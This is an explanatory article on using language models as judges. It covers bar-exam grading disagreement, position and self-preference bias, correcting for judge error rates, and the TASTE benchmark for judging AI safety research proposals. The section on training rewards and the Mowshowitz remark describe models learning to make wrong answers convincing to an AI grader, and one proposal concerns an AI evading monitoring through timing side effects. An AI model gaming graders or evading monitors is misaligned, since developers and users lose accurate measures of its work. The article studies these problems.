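*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists rubrics and references as common ways to help a judge. A rubric sets out what to value, such as accuracy over style, but unlike a reference, it doesn't provide the information needed to check a specific claim, such as that a company owes $4,875.

Rubrics also leave room for interpretation. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and machine grades for essays in the Thai bar exam. One essay reached the right conclusions but did not cite Section 1023/1, the provision that decides the case. The grades were:

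| Grader | Grade |
|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 |
| Examiner B | 7 |
| Examiner C | 8 |
| Claude | 5.5 |
| Gemini | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 |

The judges flagged the missing citation but still placed the essay in a grading tier for correct answers with acceptable reasoning. Examiner A gave minimal credit because the decisive provision was missing, whereas examiner B considered it implicit in the argument. A clearer rule about missing provisions might have reduced the examiners' disagreement, but someone would first have had to decide which of them was right.

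All three judges came closer to the examiners' average, 5.3, than any examiner did. Scores this close would correlate very well with average grades, but the average doesn't show that the examiners disagreed about whether the essay should fail. In an older case, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a language model's grades for a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the examining committee's.

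### Order, length and the judge's own answers

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. For example, a judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it repeats a comparison. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges already in commercial use whose reliability on repeated tests was above 0.95, but whose position bias was above 0.10, a level the study calls severe. Evaluators can detect this bias by swapping the order of the answers, but not by repeating the same prompt.

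*Reliability without Validity* also found little bias towards long answers, with a value below 0.011 for every judge, but Zarei and colleagues found a strong preference for longer summaries. The two studies used different measures and texts, and the first used only one pairwise rubric, so length bias may depend heavily on the task and the prompt.

Judges also favour their own answers. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models accepted their own wrong answers as correct more often than those of other models. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or was given its own answer as the reference. A human reference reduced both these errors and the favouritism.

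If people have checked some of the judge's verdicts, a developer can correct for such errors. Let q be the true share of correct answers, TPR the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share accepted = TPR · q + FPR · (1 − q)

q = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of a system's answers, the system's estimated accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3) = 50%.

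The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose the judge also evaluates its own model, which is also right half the time, and accepts 50% of that model's wrong answers. It then accepts 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the model's answers. Correcting with the usual FPR of 30% gives an estimated accuracy of 67%, which makes the judge's own model appear much better than an equally accurate system.

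*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into a statistical estimate and can allow the judge's performance to differ between groups of outputs. This would address the problem if the groups separated the judge's own answers from the rest. The groups could also separate questions the judge can answer from those it can't.

### Choosing between research proposals

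Research proposals are hard to judge because nobody can look up which ones will turn out to be valuable. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could match the preferences of AI safety researchers. One proposal in the study is to investigate whether an AI system can evade monitoring more easily if it can observe side effects of the monitoring software, such as delays. Whether this is worth several months of work depends on what future systems will be like.

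Baig and colleagues used human agreement as the standard because many questions in the field have no verifiable measure of progress. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 (typical machine output) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Each proposal received separate scores from four of them, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

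The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of these proposals. In each pair, one researcher scored the two proposals at least 2 points apart and was strongly confident in both scores, and that researcher's preference is used as the correct answer. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores agreed with the preferences 77% of the time.

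The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Two of the models' problems also occur in other judging tasks. Reversing the order of the proposals changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the reported scores average over both orders. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct choices.

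The researchers' rubric helped some models much more than others. These are the accuracies in percent, with and without the rubric and examples of the researchers' earlier ratings:

| Model | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

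The headline 60% figure comes from the rubric-only version. Kimi K3 did better when examples were included, but Baig and colleagues rejected the version with examples because models often used them as a shortcut, for instance by checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Whether any model beat guessing

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests. Fable 5 had the best score, at the top of this range, but if 19 models all guessed independently, the best would also score about 60% on average. Their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The actual scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points and an average of 52%. The main results are therefore what one would expect if no model had any ability at this task.

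There is some evidence that Fable 5 judges proposals more accurately when it reasons more. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% in one test and from 46% to 58% in another, where it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both tests. But the tests are not independent, because they use the same 92 pairs. Opus 5 gained about as much from a change in the prompt's wording. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 62% when the prompt asked which proposal it preferred, instead of which one the researchers preferred.

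In November 2026 Sarah Wang reran the benchmark. Two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Newer models can solve problems that earlier ones could not, so this suggests that greater general ability does not automatically make a model agree with these researchers. However, a score slightly below 50% is no more informative than one slightly above. Only a score below about 40% would be good evidence that a model systematically prefers what the researchers reject.

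The 92 pairs also contain less information than 92 independent judgements would. They involve only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. Two researchers supplied the correct answers for 65 of the pairs, so a model could do badly mainly by disagreeing with those two.

The human figure of 77% is also uncertain. It is based on 85 pairs, because the other seven produced ties. Four proposals had appeared in so many pairs that Baig and colleagues had to drop some of these pairs, and other ways of choosing which to drop gave estimates from 70% to 82%. They think 77% is slightly too low, because their method often compares scores from two people who may use the scale differently. But it could also be too high, because they kept the kinds of pairs on which researchers had agreed most and measured agreement using the same ratings.

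Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. Some disagreements came from mistakes, such as misreading the proposal (17%) or not knowing about earlier work (9%). In other cases, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). Discussion can correct a misreading, but it may not settle how much novelty should count. On pairs where researchers weigh such criteria differently, a model's choice may be reasonable even if it differs from the label.

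A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the models nor the researchers had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since the models used few tokens and the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with experts' quick impressions, which might change if they had a day to investigate.

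Models do much better when experiments can show which ideas work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computation as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same result (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks also differ in that TasteVal lets the model revise its plan after each experiment. But a model that designs experiments well can still be a poor judge of which proposals researchers will prefer.

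### Judges' scores as training rewards

Developers also use judges to train models. The model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces answers the judge overrates as well as good ones, as happens when optimizing for any metric.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones will accept 360 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, or 540 in total. Training on the judge's verdicts rewards those 180 wrong answers as much as the accepted correct ones, so it also favours whatever made them convincing, such as a confident tone. If the model learns to make every wrong answer convincing, the judge will accept all 600 wrong answers and the same 360 correct ones, or 960 in total. The acceptance rate rises from 54% to 96%, but the model still gets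 only 400 questions right.

The statistical correction described above would fail here if it used the old error rates. A developer who still assumed a false positive rate of 30% would estimate that (0.96 − 0.3)/0.6 = 110% of answers were correct, which is impossible. After a smaller change in the model's answers, the estimate could be wrong but still look plausible, so people would have to check new answers as training proceeds.

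The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will value, which may not be what the user wanted. This is his impression of the finished model, and he did not measure how training affected it.

For the finance questions, developers can reduce the risk by giving the judge verified references. They have no such references for research proposals, where the judges agree with experts about as often as they would by guessing. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to test training methods meant to improve research judgement, while keeping its pairs out of the training data. At its current size, TASTE can detect only large improvements. A model would need a true accuracy of about 64% to have an 80% chance of scoring significantly above guessing.
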